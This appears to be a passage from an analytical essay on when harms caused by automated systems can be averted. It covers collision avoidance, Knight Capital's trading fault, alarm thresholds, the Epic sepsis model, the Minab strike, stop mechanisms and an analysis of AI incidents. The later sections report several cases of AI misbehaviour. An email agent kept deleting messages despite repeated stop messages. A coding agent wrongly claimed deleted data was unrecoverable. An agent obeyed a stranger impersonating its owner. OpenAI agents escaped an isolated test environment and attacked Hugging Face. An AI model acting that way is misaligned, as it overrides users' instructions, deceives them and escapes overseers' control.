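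The last moment to avert harm can come long before anything looks wrong. In another of LaValle's examples, a small aeroplane flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. It can't stop in mid-air and may not be able to turn around, so a crash may be inevitable from every state inside the cave. If so, a crash is also inevitable from any state outside the cave where the aeroplane can no longer avoid flying in. A car in a dead-end alley doesn't have this problem, because it can stop and stay there.

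A state can consist of administrative facts rather than physical ones. In the benefits case, these could be the date, whether the notice has gone out, and whether the office has registered an objection. Suppose the office took five days to register an objection and would start taking money on day 28 unless one had been registered. The claimant would then have to object by day 23 to prevent this, even though the letter gave her until day 28.

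### What makes the safe set larger or smaller

A shorter delay, stronger brakes and a lower speed each enlarge the set of states from which the car can stop. The human driver initially needs 58.6 m to stop. Improving the brakes from 7 to 8 m/s² reduces this distance to 55.0 m. Cutting her delay by one second instead reduces it to 38.6 m, as does slowing by 18 km/h, from 20 to 15 m/s, with the original delay.

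Prediction matters when the obstacle can move. If the car is following another and both are travelling at 20 m/s, the gap it needs depends on what the car ahead might do.

| What the car ahead might do | Gap needed with a 0.5 s delay | Gap needed with a 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly keep its speed | Any gap | Any gap |
| Brake at up to 7 m/s² | 10 m | 30 m |
| Stop dead, for example by hitting something | 38.6 m | 58.6 m |

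Each row allows for more possibilities than the one above, so fewer states remain safe. Better prediction has the opposite effect. If the following driver could rule out a dead stop, she would need 30 m instead of 58.6 m, even with the same car and reactions.

If nothing limits what others might do, the safe set can be empty. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) notes that planners cannot guarantee a viable path unless they assume something about the obstacles. Even perfect prediction does not always help. Goodall describes an automated car waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on all sides, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car has nowhere to go, so it could be hit even if it knew everything and reacted instantly, whereas the truck driver could prevent the crash by looking up.

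Designers usually need the worst-case safe set. An investigator can instead calculate the window by taking other people's actual behaviour as given, as with Ben's refusal to sign. Suppose a driver was following 20 m behind another car when it braked gently, and she hit it. She was outside her worst-case safe set before anyone braked, but she may still have had several seconds in which braking would have prevented the crash.

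### Why the calculation is hard

The number of states grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the system. If an analyst divides each quantity into 100 steps, three quantities give a million states and six give a trillion. Derajić reports that computing a single solution can take seconds to minutes, even for robots described by only a few quantities. A moving robot would need a new solution whenever its sensors detected something new, but it has only fractions of a second for each decision.

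Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011) explain in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* that calculating the inevitable collision states for each obstacle separately is not enough. A car may be able to avoid a cyclist by steering left and a lorry by steering right, yet be unable to avoid both. Ordinarily the calculation has to start again whenever another object appears, but the paper proposes a way to add objects one at a time.

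Engineers therefore use approximations:

- They test a limited number of manoeuvres, such as full braking and maximum steering to either side. This is fast, but it can miss a manoeuvre that would have worked. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, avoid this sampling for static surroundings by enlarging the obstacles in the space of states.
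- They replace certainty with probability. In crowds, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found that the set of possible inevitable states is so large that a robot has to stop and wait too often. Their method estimates the chance of a collision from each state, and the robot's operator has to decide how much risk to accept.
- They do the slow calculation in advance. Derajić trains neural networks on solved examples, and a robot can then evaluate the network in real time. The network learns only how much to subtract from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle to allow for the robot's movement. It can therefore never mark the inside of a detected obstacle as safe, but if it subtracts too little it can still approve a state from which the robot can't stop.

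*Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* describes most earlier approximations as either too conservative or without proper guarantees. Which error is worse depends on who is using the result. An approximation that finds too few safe states makes a robot brake earlier than it has to, which is usually harmless. But an investigator who uses the same approximation will classify some preventable crashes as inevitable. A manufacturer could then present a cautious design calculation as evidence that its car could not have avoided the crash.

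### Marking collisions as unavoidable in a driving test

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), a test of driving models, uses such an approximation. It inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into camera images from real drives. Each object is placed where the front of the moving car would be 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later if it continued as recorded. The test has two sets, ReactNAV with 3,228 samples and ReactPAI with 1,045, recorded at speeds between 5 and 40 km/h.

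Theodoridis and colleagues mark a collision as unavoidable if braking at any constant rate up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path would still lead to an at-fault collision with the object within 4 seconds. They found unavoidable collisions only at the 0.5-second look-ahead, where these make up 22 percent of the samples in ReactNAV and 28 percent in ReactPAI.

The stopping formula explains why there are none at longer look-aheads. A car travelling at a steady v metres per second is v × t metres from a stationary object t seconds ahead, and it needs v²/16 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time if v is greater than 16t. That limit is 8 m/s (29 km/h) for a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds and 58 km/h for 1.0 second, and none of the cars were going faster than 58 km/h.

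The criterion allows no time for detection or decision. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking could not prevent any collision with a stationary object at the 0.5-second look-ahead, or those above 29 km/h at the 1.0-second look-ahead. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, braking would come too late at the three shorter look-aheads, whatever the speed. The criterion also leaves out swerving, which might have prevented some of the collisions counted as unavoidable. The 22 and 28 percent figures therefore apply to braking that starts immediately, and would be different for an actual driver.

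The six models in the test mostly failed even when there was time to brake. In the best case, with a standing pedestrian 2.0 seconds ahead, 62 percent of the plans from one model, Alpamayo 1.5, were still unsafe. Leaving out the unavoidable collisions changed the models' improvement in safety scores by at most 0.2 percentage points. Lack of time therefore can't explain most of the failures. Brief additional training on edited scenes made another model, ReCogDrive, brake much harder, so its developers could have prevented many of the released model's collisions.

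### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. A setting meant to turn on the new code turned on Power Peg instead. The part of Power Peg that stopped it once an order was complete no longer worked, so 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

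The loss averages about $10 million a minute. It did not build up evenly, because it depended on share prices and on what Knight later got for the unwanted shares, but the average gives a rough idea of what a delay cost. At that rate, if staff had taken five minutes to notice the fault and disconnect the system, Knight would have lost about $50 million and avoided losing about $410 million more. No single moment after trading opened was the last chance to prevent the whole loss, because some of it became unavoidable every minute.

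The staff spent those minutes looking for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. They could have disconnected the system without finding the cause, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so.

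Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, which together grew by an average of roughly $148 million a minute. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average pace, the positions would have passed that limit in about one second. A program could act in that time, but a person could not detect the problem, decide and act so quickly.

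The window looks much longer if the clock starts before the market opened at 9:30 a.m.

| Where the clock starts | Time before trading opened | What someone at Knight could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, when Knight changed the old code without retesting it | About 7 years | Retest or delete Power Peg |
| July 27, 2012, when Knight began installing the new code | About 5 days | Have a second technician check all eight servers |
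| 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when the first automated e-mail went out | 89 minutes | Read the e-mails and fix the eighth server |
| 9:30 a.m., when trading opened | None | Disconnect the system and limit the loss |

Between 8:01 and the opening, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the order-sending system and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Someone who read and understood them would have had 89 minutes, probably long enough to find the missing code or keep the system offline. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. People watching only the trading positions saw the first sign after the losses had begun. The SEC concluded that either a procedure for monitoring these e-mails or a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the events.

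Counting from an earlier point leaves more time to prevent the harm, but the signs of danger are usually weaker then. A retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg would no longer stop when it should. However, Knight had not used Power Peg for two years, and it would have been hard to foresee that anyone would switch it on again.

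## What the agent could have known

An agent with plenty of time to avert a harm may still fail because it doesn't know the harm is coming. It may lack that knowledge for several reasons, which call for different remedies and very different amounts of resources. The table shows four of these reasons, using variations on the double wage entry that led to the wrong debt notice.

| Gap in information | Example | What would close it | Main cost |
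|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the office could observe the danger | The tax office passes on only monthly totals, so two entries look like one large wage | Itemised wage data | A new agreement with the tax office, and more personal data to protect |
| Someone could have observed it but didn't | Both entries are in the file, which nobody opens | A rule that looks for duplicates, or time to open files | A few days of programming, or five minutes per file |
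| A warning was lost among false alarms | The program flags duplicates, but most belong to people with two similar jobs, and the caseworker clears the flags unread | A more accurate detector, or more time per flag | Development work, or staff |
| Someone who knew could not act | The employer's payroll clerk spots the mistake but can't reach anyone who could stop the notice | A correction line whose staff can withhold notices | People to read and check the messages |

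Whether a danger is observable depends on who is looking and with what equipment. The Tesla in the Williston crash could not identify the crossing truck, though a driver watching the road might have. An agent that can't observe a danger can sometimes act on the possibility of one. Drivers do this when they slow down before a blind bend, although they lose time when the road beyond is clear.

Closing one gap can also widen another. If the correction line accepts every complaint, its staff may soon face hundreds of messages, most of them mistaken, and miss the one from the payroll clerk.

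### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions, 50 of them harmful. A detector that catches 90 percent of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would raise about 543 alarms, 45 of them real and about 498 false. Since only about 8 percent of the alarms are real, a reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right about 92 percent of the time.

This is mostly because harmful decisions are rare. If 500 of the 10,000 were harmful, the same detector would raise 925 alarms, and 450 of them, or 49 percent, would be real.

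Most detectors score each decision and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which the office can adjust. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical. They are based on a proper review taking 10 minutes.

| Threshold | Harms caught | Harms missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 49 | 1 | 1,493 | 3% | 257 hours |
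| Low | 45 | 5 | 498 | 8% | 90 hours |
| High | 35 | 15 | 100 | 26% | 22 hours |
| Very high | 25 | 25 | 20 | 56% | 7 hours |

If the office has only 40 hours for reviews, it can deal with 240 alarms. Reviewers who took them in random order and judged each one correctly would stop about 8 harms at the very low threshold, 20 at the low one, 35 at the high one and 25 at the very high one. The high threshold works best even though the detector misses 15 harms at that setting. Reviewers could avoid much of the loss at the lower thresholds by starting with the highest scores, because the extra alarms would then be reviewed last.

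An office with more money can pay for more hours of review, but each reduction in the threshold costs more per harm prevented than the one before. Lowering it from very high to high takes about 1.5 extra hours for each additional harm prevented, from high to low takes 6.8 hours, and from low to very low takes about 42. At €50 an hour, that is about €75, €340 and €2,080 per harm. If the harm is the wrongful loss of €1,800, the last reduction costs more per harm prevented than the claimant would lose. The office might still choose it if she could lose her home without that money.

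These figures assume that reviewers read the five-hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. If the many false alarms led them to skip half of all alarms, the low threshold would prevent only 22 or 23 harms, even with unlimited review hours.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals have faced the same problem with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

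In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an external validation, a test of the model on patients outside the developer's data. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) recounts that the model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases in that test. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) cites a sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases caught, of 33 percent for admitted patients and reports that 12 percent of the model's alerts were correct. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would flag 33 of them and about 242 patients without it.

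Santoro blames the hospital's records, which he describes as incomplete and inconsistently coded. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests other causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order adds little to what she knows. The researchers also ran both the original model and a 2022 version on patients from the same hospitals, and the newer version did better at every site, so the records probably weren't the whole problem.

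Their study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, including Michigan's. To compare sites, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of patients with sepsis. Of the patients flagged by the new version, 13 to 26 percent had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original. In the cases it caught, the new version's median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the site, and 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the condition, such as an order for antibiotics. So staff often had time to act on a correct alert.

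However, the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the results look much worse for individual scores than for patients. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* similarly reports that 14.5 percent of flagged hospital stays involved sepsis, but only about 4 percent of individual alerts were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces their number but does not make them more accurate.

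The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without blood count results. Depending on the site, 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the model could not have reliably predicted them. Faster blood tests would close part of this gap but would take nurses' time and laboratory capacity. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the original.

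### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's total of 182.

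On March 11 The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which was running the war, had set the missiles' coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. An official and another person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account. Most of the details come from anonymous sources because the Pentagon has not released the inquiry. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to withhold it until after the elections. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

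The change at the site was visible in commercial satellite images. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the neighbouring base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to check older records against newer imagery. The preliminary inquiry had not established why nobody did so effectively here.

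The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The information never reached the people who could have used it, just as the university's information never reached Tatiana Tarasoff's parents. Connecting the systems is expensive, and the Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing the database, which dates from the 1980s.

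Commanders may also have had a more general warning. CNN's sources told Cohen that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, for the sake of "expediency". These warnings appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If most targets carried the same warning, commanders could have learned little from it about this one. But if they understood it and went ahead to save time, they had enough information to know they should check.

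People disagree about AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and helps select targets. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag the age of data and request further checks, so if this one used old data, someone had failed to configure it properly.

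The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this establishes that AI chose to attack a school, and Central Command's head says that humans made the final decisions. Still, software could have contributed without making the decision. Officials say Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, leaving less opportunity to question a record. Some alerts were reportedly ignored, and commanders needed to act on those. Other reports, which may concern different tools, describe staff waiting for alerts that never came, and in that case someone needed to find out what the software checked.

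### A second person with the same record

A common response to such errors is to add a human reviewer. Santoro argues that a person consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion about the school as a machine. The point applies to any reviewer who has only the information the system had.

Suppose that of the 50 harmful decisions in 10,000, 40 rest on wrong wage records and 10 on the program's misreading of correct ones. A reviewer who reads the same records and spots 90 percent of the misreadings will catch 9 harmful decisions. A second, equally good reviewer will probably catch the one that remains. Neither will catch any of the other 40, because wrong records look the same to them as correct ones. Their only know-how strategy for those cases is to withhold notices that look correct. A single reviewer who calls the employers and uncovers 90 percent of the wrong records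 will catch 36 of those 40 decisions.

People sometimes know things that aren't in the record, or find an entry implausible and ask about it, so Santoro's claim applies to a person who only reads the database. Other sources were available at Minab. The military's review process has traditionally included imagery specialists, and one with a recent picture could have seen the playground. Central Command also had a team whose work included mapping the civilians around a target, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. Officials told the Los Angeles Times it is unclear whether a review by the team would have raised questions about the school.

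### When an agent should have found out

An agent may be ignorant of a danger because it chose not to test, keep records or ask. Whether it should have done so depends on what the information was worth beforehand and what it would have cost. A simple estimate of the value of a check is:

(chance that something is wrong) × (chance that the check reveals it) × (loss averted)

Suppose again that one debt notice in 10,000 rests on a duplicate wage entry and would cost the claimant €1,800. Opening the file always reveals the error, so checking a notice is worth €0.18 on average, but it takes a caseworker five minutes, which costs about €4.17 at €50 an hour. She has no good reason to open a file unless something about it looks odd. But the benefits office could pay €2,000 for a rule that detects duplicates automatically. If it sends 100,000 notices a year, the rule would prevent about ten wrong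 ones, worth €18,000. The office should therefore have found out about the errors, even though the caseworker had no duty to. However, a check is worth nothing if the result comes too late to use or if the office would send the notice regardless.

Testing a system before use often gives the most benefit for the effort, because one test can inform thousands of decisions. Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could therefore miss many more cases or raise many more alarms than it expected. It could find this out beforehand by testing the threshold on its own past patients' records.

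Records matter because a detector gives no alert when it misses a harmful decision. In the earlier example, the low-threshold detector misses 5 harmful decisions among the roughly 9,457 it doesn't flag. A random sample of 200 of these would include a harmful one only about one time in ten. Logging successful appeals and tracing each one back to the decision the detector missed would usually take less work than sampling, but it finds only the errors that claimants appeal.

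Asking a question can take even less effort. Central Command could have asked Palantir whether Maven would detect outdated records. The answer might not have revealed the problem with the school, but staff would have learned from it whether they needed to look for outdated records themselves.

Checking every target would have taken more work. The United States hit over 1,000 in the first 24 hours. If comparing each with a recent image took an hour, the work would have occupied 25 analysts for a 40-hour week. A fuller review takes longer. When the United States began updating several thousand North Korean targets in 2017, updating the critical information alone took more than a year. Commanders could also have left targets with old, unchecked records off the first day's list, though this would have had some military disadvantage.

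The laws of war limit how far an attacker can weigh such disadvantages against civilian lives. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure went beyond negligence.

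A duty to find out has to be judged by what the agent knew at the time. Otherwise, critics can object, it makes every harm preventable in hindsight, because after almost any accident someone can name a test that would have exposed the danger, and the test usually looks easy. The caseworker needed only five minutes with one file, but she didn't know which one. To be sure of finding it, she would have had to open all 10,000, at a cost of about €41,700, to prevent a loss of €1,800. Given what she knew, she had no duty to search.

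This reply creates another problem, because an agent could lighten its duty by avoiding information. Its duty should therefore also depend on whether the signs it already had justified looking further. In the Minab case, there was reason to check old records before relying on them, even without suspecting that particular school. Outdated maps had contributed to the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office described the targeting database as having "long-standing deficiencies".

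The estimate also depends on which cases the agent groups together. A duplicate might affect one notice in 10,000 overall but one in 20 from an employer that has made the mistake before. At one in 20, opening a file is worth €90, and the caseworker should spend the five minutes if she knows the employer's history. An investigator who chooses the group after the accident can make almost any danger look likely, so it is fairer to use a group that the agent could have identified from its own records at the time.

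## Who had the means and the authority to stop the system

An agent that learns of a danger in time must also be able to act on it. If an automated system is already running, this usually means stopping the system or something it has set in motion. That requires a technical means, the authority to use it, and someone able and willing to use it. A caseworker who spots a wrong debt notice needs a way to remove it from the batch, her office's permission to remove it, and the willingness to displease a manager who wants the batch sent on schedule.

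Unlike a caseworker who lacks the means or the authority to stop the system, one who has both but doesn't bother to use them could have prevented the harm. But the claimant can't make her act, so for the claimant her unwillingness is as much of an obstacle as a lack of means.

### A button nobody pressed

In a recent case that involved no software, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt dangerous technologies, recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*,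 about 12 people walked past before someone called for help, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

Riders could stop the escalator by pressing a red button at either end. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes a statement from the transit authority pointing out that everyone had the authority to do so. The first riders to pass could therefore probably have saved him. Two people pulled at him briefly before moving on, so unwillingness to help doesn't fully explain why the riders didn't stop the escalator. They may not have noticed the button or thought of it. A rider who didn't know about the button had no know-how strategy for stopping the escalator, even if the button was beside her.

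Making the button more conspicuous could encourage pranksters to press it and make riders fall. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator buttons for this reason, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. After McCluskey's death, the Boston authority ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead pressed the button. The campaign may have helped, but one rescue is little evidence, especially since someone was standing very close this time.

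Even people with a duty to act may not do so. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project which found that pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it.

### Stop messages that didn't work

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, gave a software agent called OpenClaw access to her e-mail. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway, and continued after she repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop. In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026), she describes running to the computer that hosted the agent, where she ended the program by hand.

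OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of e-mails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue's own post describes the agent deleting her inbox, so the agent probably deleted at least some e-mails.

Yue had the information, the authority and the will to stop the agent, and she could do so from the host computer. But she first tried to stop it by sending messages to the agent itself. The agent had reportedly lost her original instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space, and her stop messages were only text for the model to take into account. Perez observes that a model's output becomes an action only when a conventional program carries it out. A more reliable stop therefore acts on that program, for example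 by ending it or withdrawing its access to an account. Running to the computer also used up part of the time Yue had to intervene. If an agent deletes two messages a second and its user needs a minute to reach the computer, the user loses 120 messages on the way.

A system that obeys anyone is also dangerous. In another case Perez reports, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Letting anyone stop an escalator is reasonable because a needless stop usually does little harm. Where a needless stop could do more damage, the system has to check who is giving the order.

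### Robodebt

Australia's automated debt assessment system, known as robodebt, sent people false debt notices. The government ran the system, so it had the means and the authority to stop it. In November 2019 the Federal Court set aside a debt in a case brought by Deanna Amato. Perez notes that by then the government had stopped raising debts by the disputed method. It seems to have needed no new technology or power to do this, so it could presumably have stopped earlier if it had been willing.

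The people who received false notices had plenty of reason to want the system stopped, but they had neither the means nor the authority to stop it. One of them could ask a court to cancel her own debt, if she realised it was wrong and could manage a lawsuit. The court had authority over the government, but it could act only once someone brought a case. Perez counts robodebt as stopped by a court, although the government acted first. Someone else could reasonably have counted it as withdrawn by its operator under pressure.

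### No stop in 972 incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful system, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. It held 1,480 incidents as of May 2026, and he used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. Perez settled disagreements partly by his own judgement and partly by rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

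In 972 of these 1,213 cases, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies or other private bodies withdrew the system in 76 cases, public agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, worked in the remaining 32.

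For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez also recorded whether one would have been feasible.

| Could someone have stopped the system? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Yes, a stop was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |
| No, not even in principle | 0 |

In 632 incidents, the system could have been stopped but was not, and in 80 percent of those, the authority to stop it was missing. One example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Perez attributes this to the lack of any institution set up to review or withdraw it. But courts heard challenges to COMPAS and did not halt it, so they arguably had the authority and chose not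 to use it.

Suppose a company can switch off its own system but nobody can require it to. One coder might call the stop available, and another might call it absent because no one had authority over the company. The two models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. The first answer is right for the company, which could have prevented the harm, and the second is right for a regulator that had no power to order the stop. The 506 incidents therefore probably include many that the operator could have stopped if it had wanted to.

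The pattern reverses for physical harm and for what Perez calls agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps with little human supervision. These include driverless cars but not automatic emergency brakes.

| Group of incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
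| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Time probably explains part of the difference. A biased scoring program can do harm for months, which gives an official time to suspend it, but a car about to hit someone needs equipment that detects the danger and brakes within a second or so. But 18 of the 51 physical cases in which technology was missing involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly where users harmed themselves or followed bad medical advice.

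Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often, in 32 percent of incidents compared with 18 percent for non-agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of agentic systems or because the systems are riskier.

### How far to trust the counts

The database contains only reported incidents. If someone quietly stops a system before it hurts anyone, the case is less likely to appear there, so the 80 percent figure can't serve as an estimate for harmful AI systems in general.

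Judgements of feasibility are also unreliable. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent, when chance alone would have produced about 41 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 for feasibility. The models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which they agreed, and changed 5. The labels for type of harm and degree of autonomy were even less reliable. He also had not planned the breakdown in the second table in advance.

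Perez's rule for coding harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, matters especially for the 506. He treated this harm as a gap in authority because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove such content. But platforms also have no reliable way to screen it before it appears, so one could call this a gap in technology.

Perez tested part of this choice by counting as technical the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, which reduced the share missing authority from 80 to 68 percent. However, the models had also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the share to 41 percent, while excluding them would make it 67 percent. Authority was therefore the more common gap in the remaining cases, but whether it was more common overall depends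 on how one classifies deepfakes.

### Stopping the system and averting the harm

Perez coded no incident as impossible to stop, but his category of possible stops includes those that needed technology nobody had yet built. He puts the Williston crash in this category because the real-time detection that would have stopped the Tesla did not yet exist. Inventing it later could not have prevented that crash. One could also argue that a stop was available but unused, because the driver had a brake pedal.

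The zero is therefore similar to Heinrich's 98 percent, since it assumes an agent with unlimited time to invent equipment and pass laws.

Stopping a deployment can also come too late for the person already hurt. Perez says that withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. He therefore doesn't count a shopping mall's decision to put away its security robots within days of one colliding with a small child, but he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Neither decision helped the victim, though both may have protected others. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, flight-control software had already contributed to two fatal crashes, so the grounding could only prevent a third crash.

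Suppose a fault in the benefits program produces two wrong debt notices a week, or 104 in a year. The office discovers the fault and switches the program off on the Monday after the sixth week's letters arrive. This prevents 92 wrong notices, but 12 have already gone out. In 8 of those cases, the claimant's 28 days to object have not run out. If the office also suspends collection, it can keep those 8 people from losing money. It can only refund what it has taken from the other 4, and a refund may not help someone who has already missed her rent.

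The same is true of software agents, whose messages, orders and payments remain after the program has stopped. People can sometimes reverse the damage, if they know they can. In a case Huang describes, a coding agent from Replit deleted 1,206 records and told its user that nobody could recover them. That was false, and if he had believed it, he might have lost recoverable data.

Stopping a system abruptly can also cause harm. Cutting the power to a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process kept under control, so operators must follow a set order to bring the plant to a safe state.

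### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Hugging Face knew it was under attack and had the means and authority to defend its own systems. But it could not switch off another company's agents, and it could not ask their operator to do so because it did not know who that was. OpenAI had the means and authority to stop its agents, but did not yet know they were behind this intrusion. Hugging Face could therefore reduce the harm it suffered once it noticed the attack, but OpenAI was better placed to prevent the harm from starting. If the agents had also attacked a company with weaker defences, Hugging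 Face's success would not necessarily have protected that company.

Control is often divided even without an attack. One firm may supply a model, another may deploy it in a software agent, and a third may own the servers the agent runs on. If the supplier stops the model, other systems may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Someone may also be able to restart the agent elsewhere after the server owner shuts it down. Investigators therefore need to ask what each firm controlled, because it's possible that no single firm could have stopped everything.

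### Who has a legal duty or power to stop a system

Perez also surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

| Instrument | Who can or must act | What they stop |
|---|---|---|
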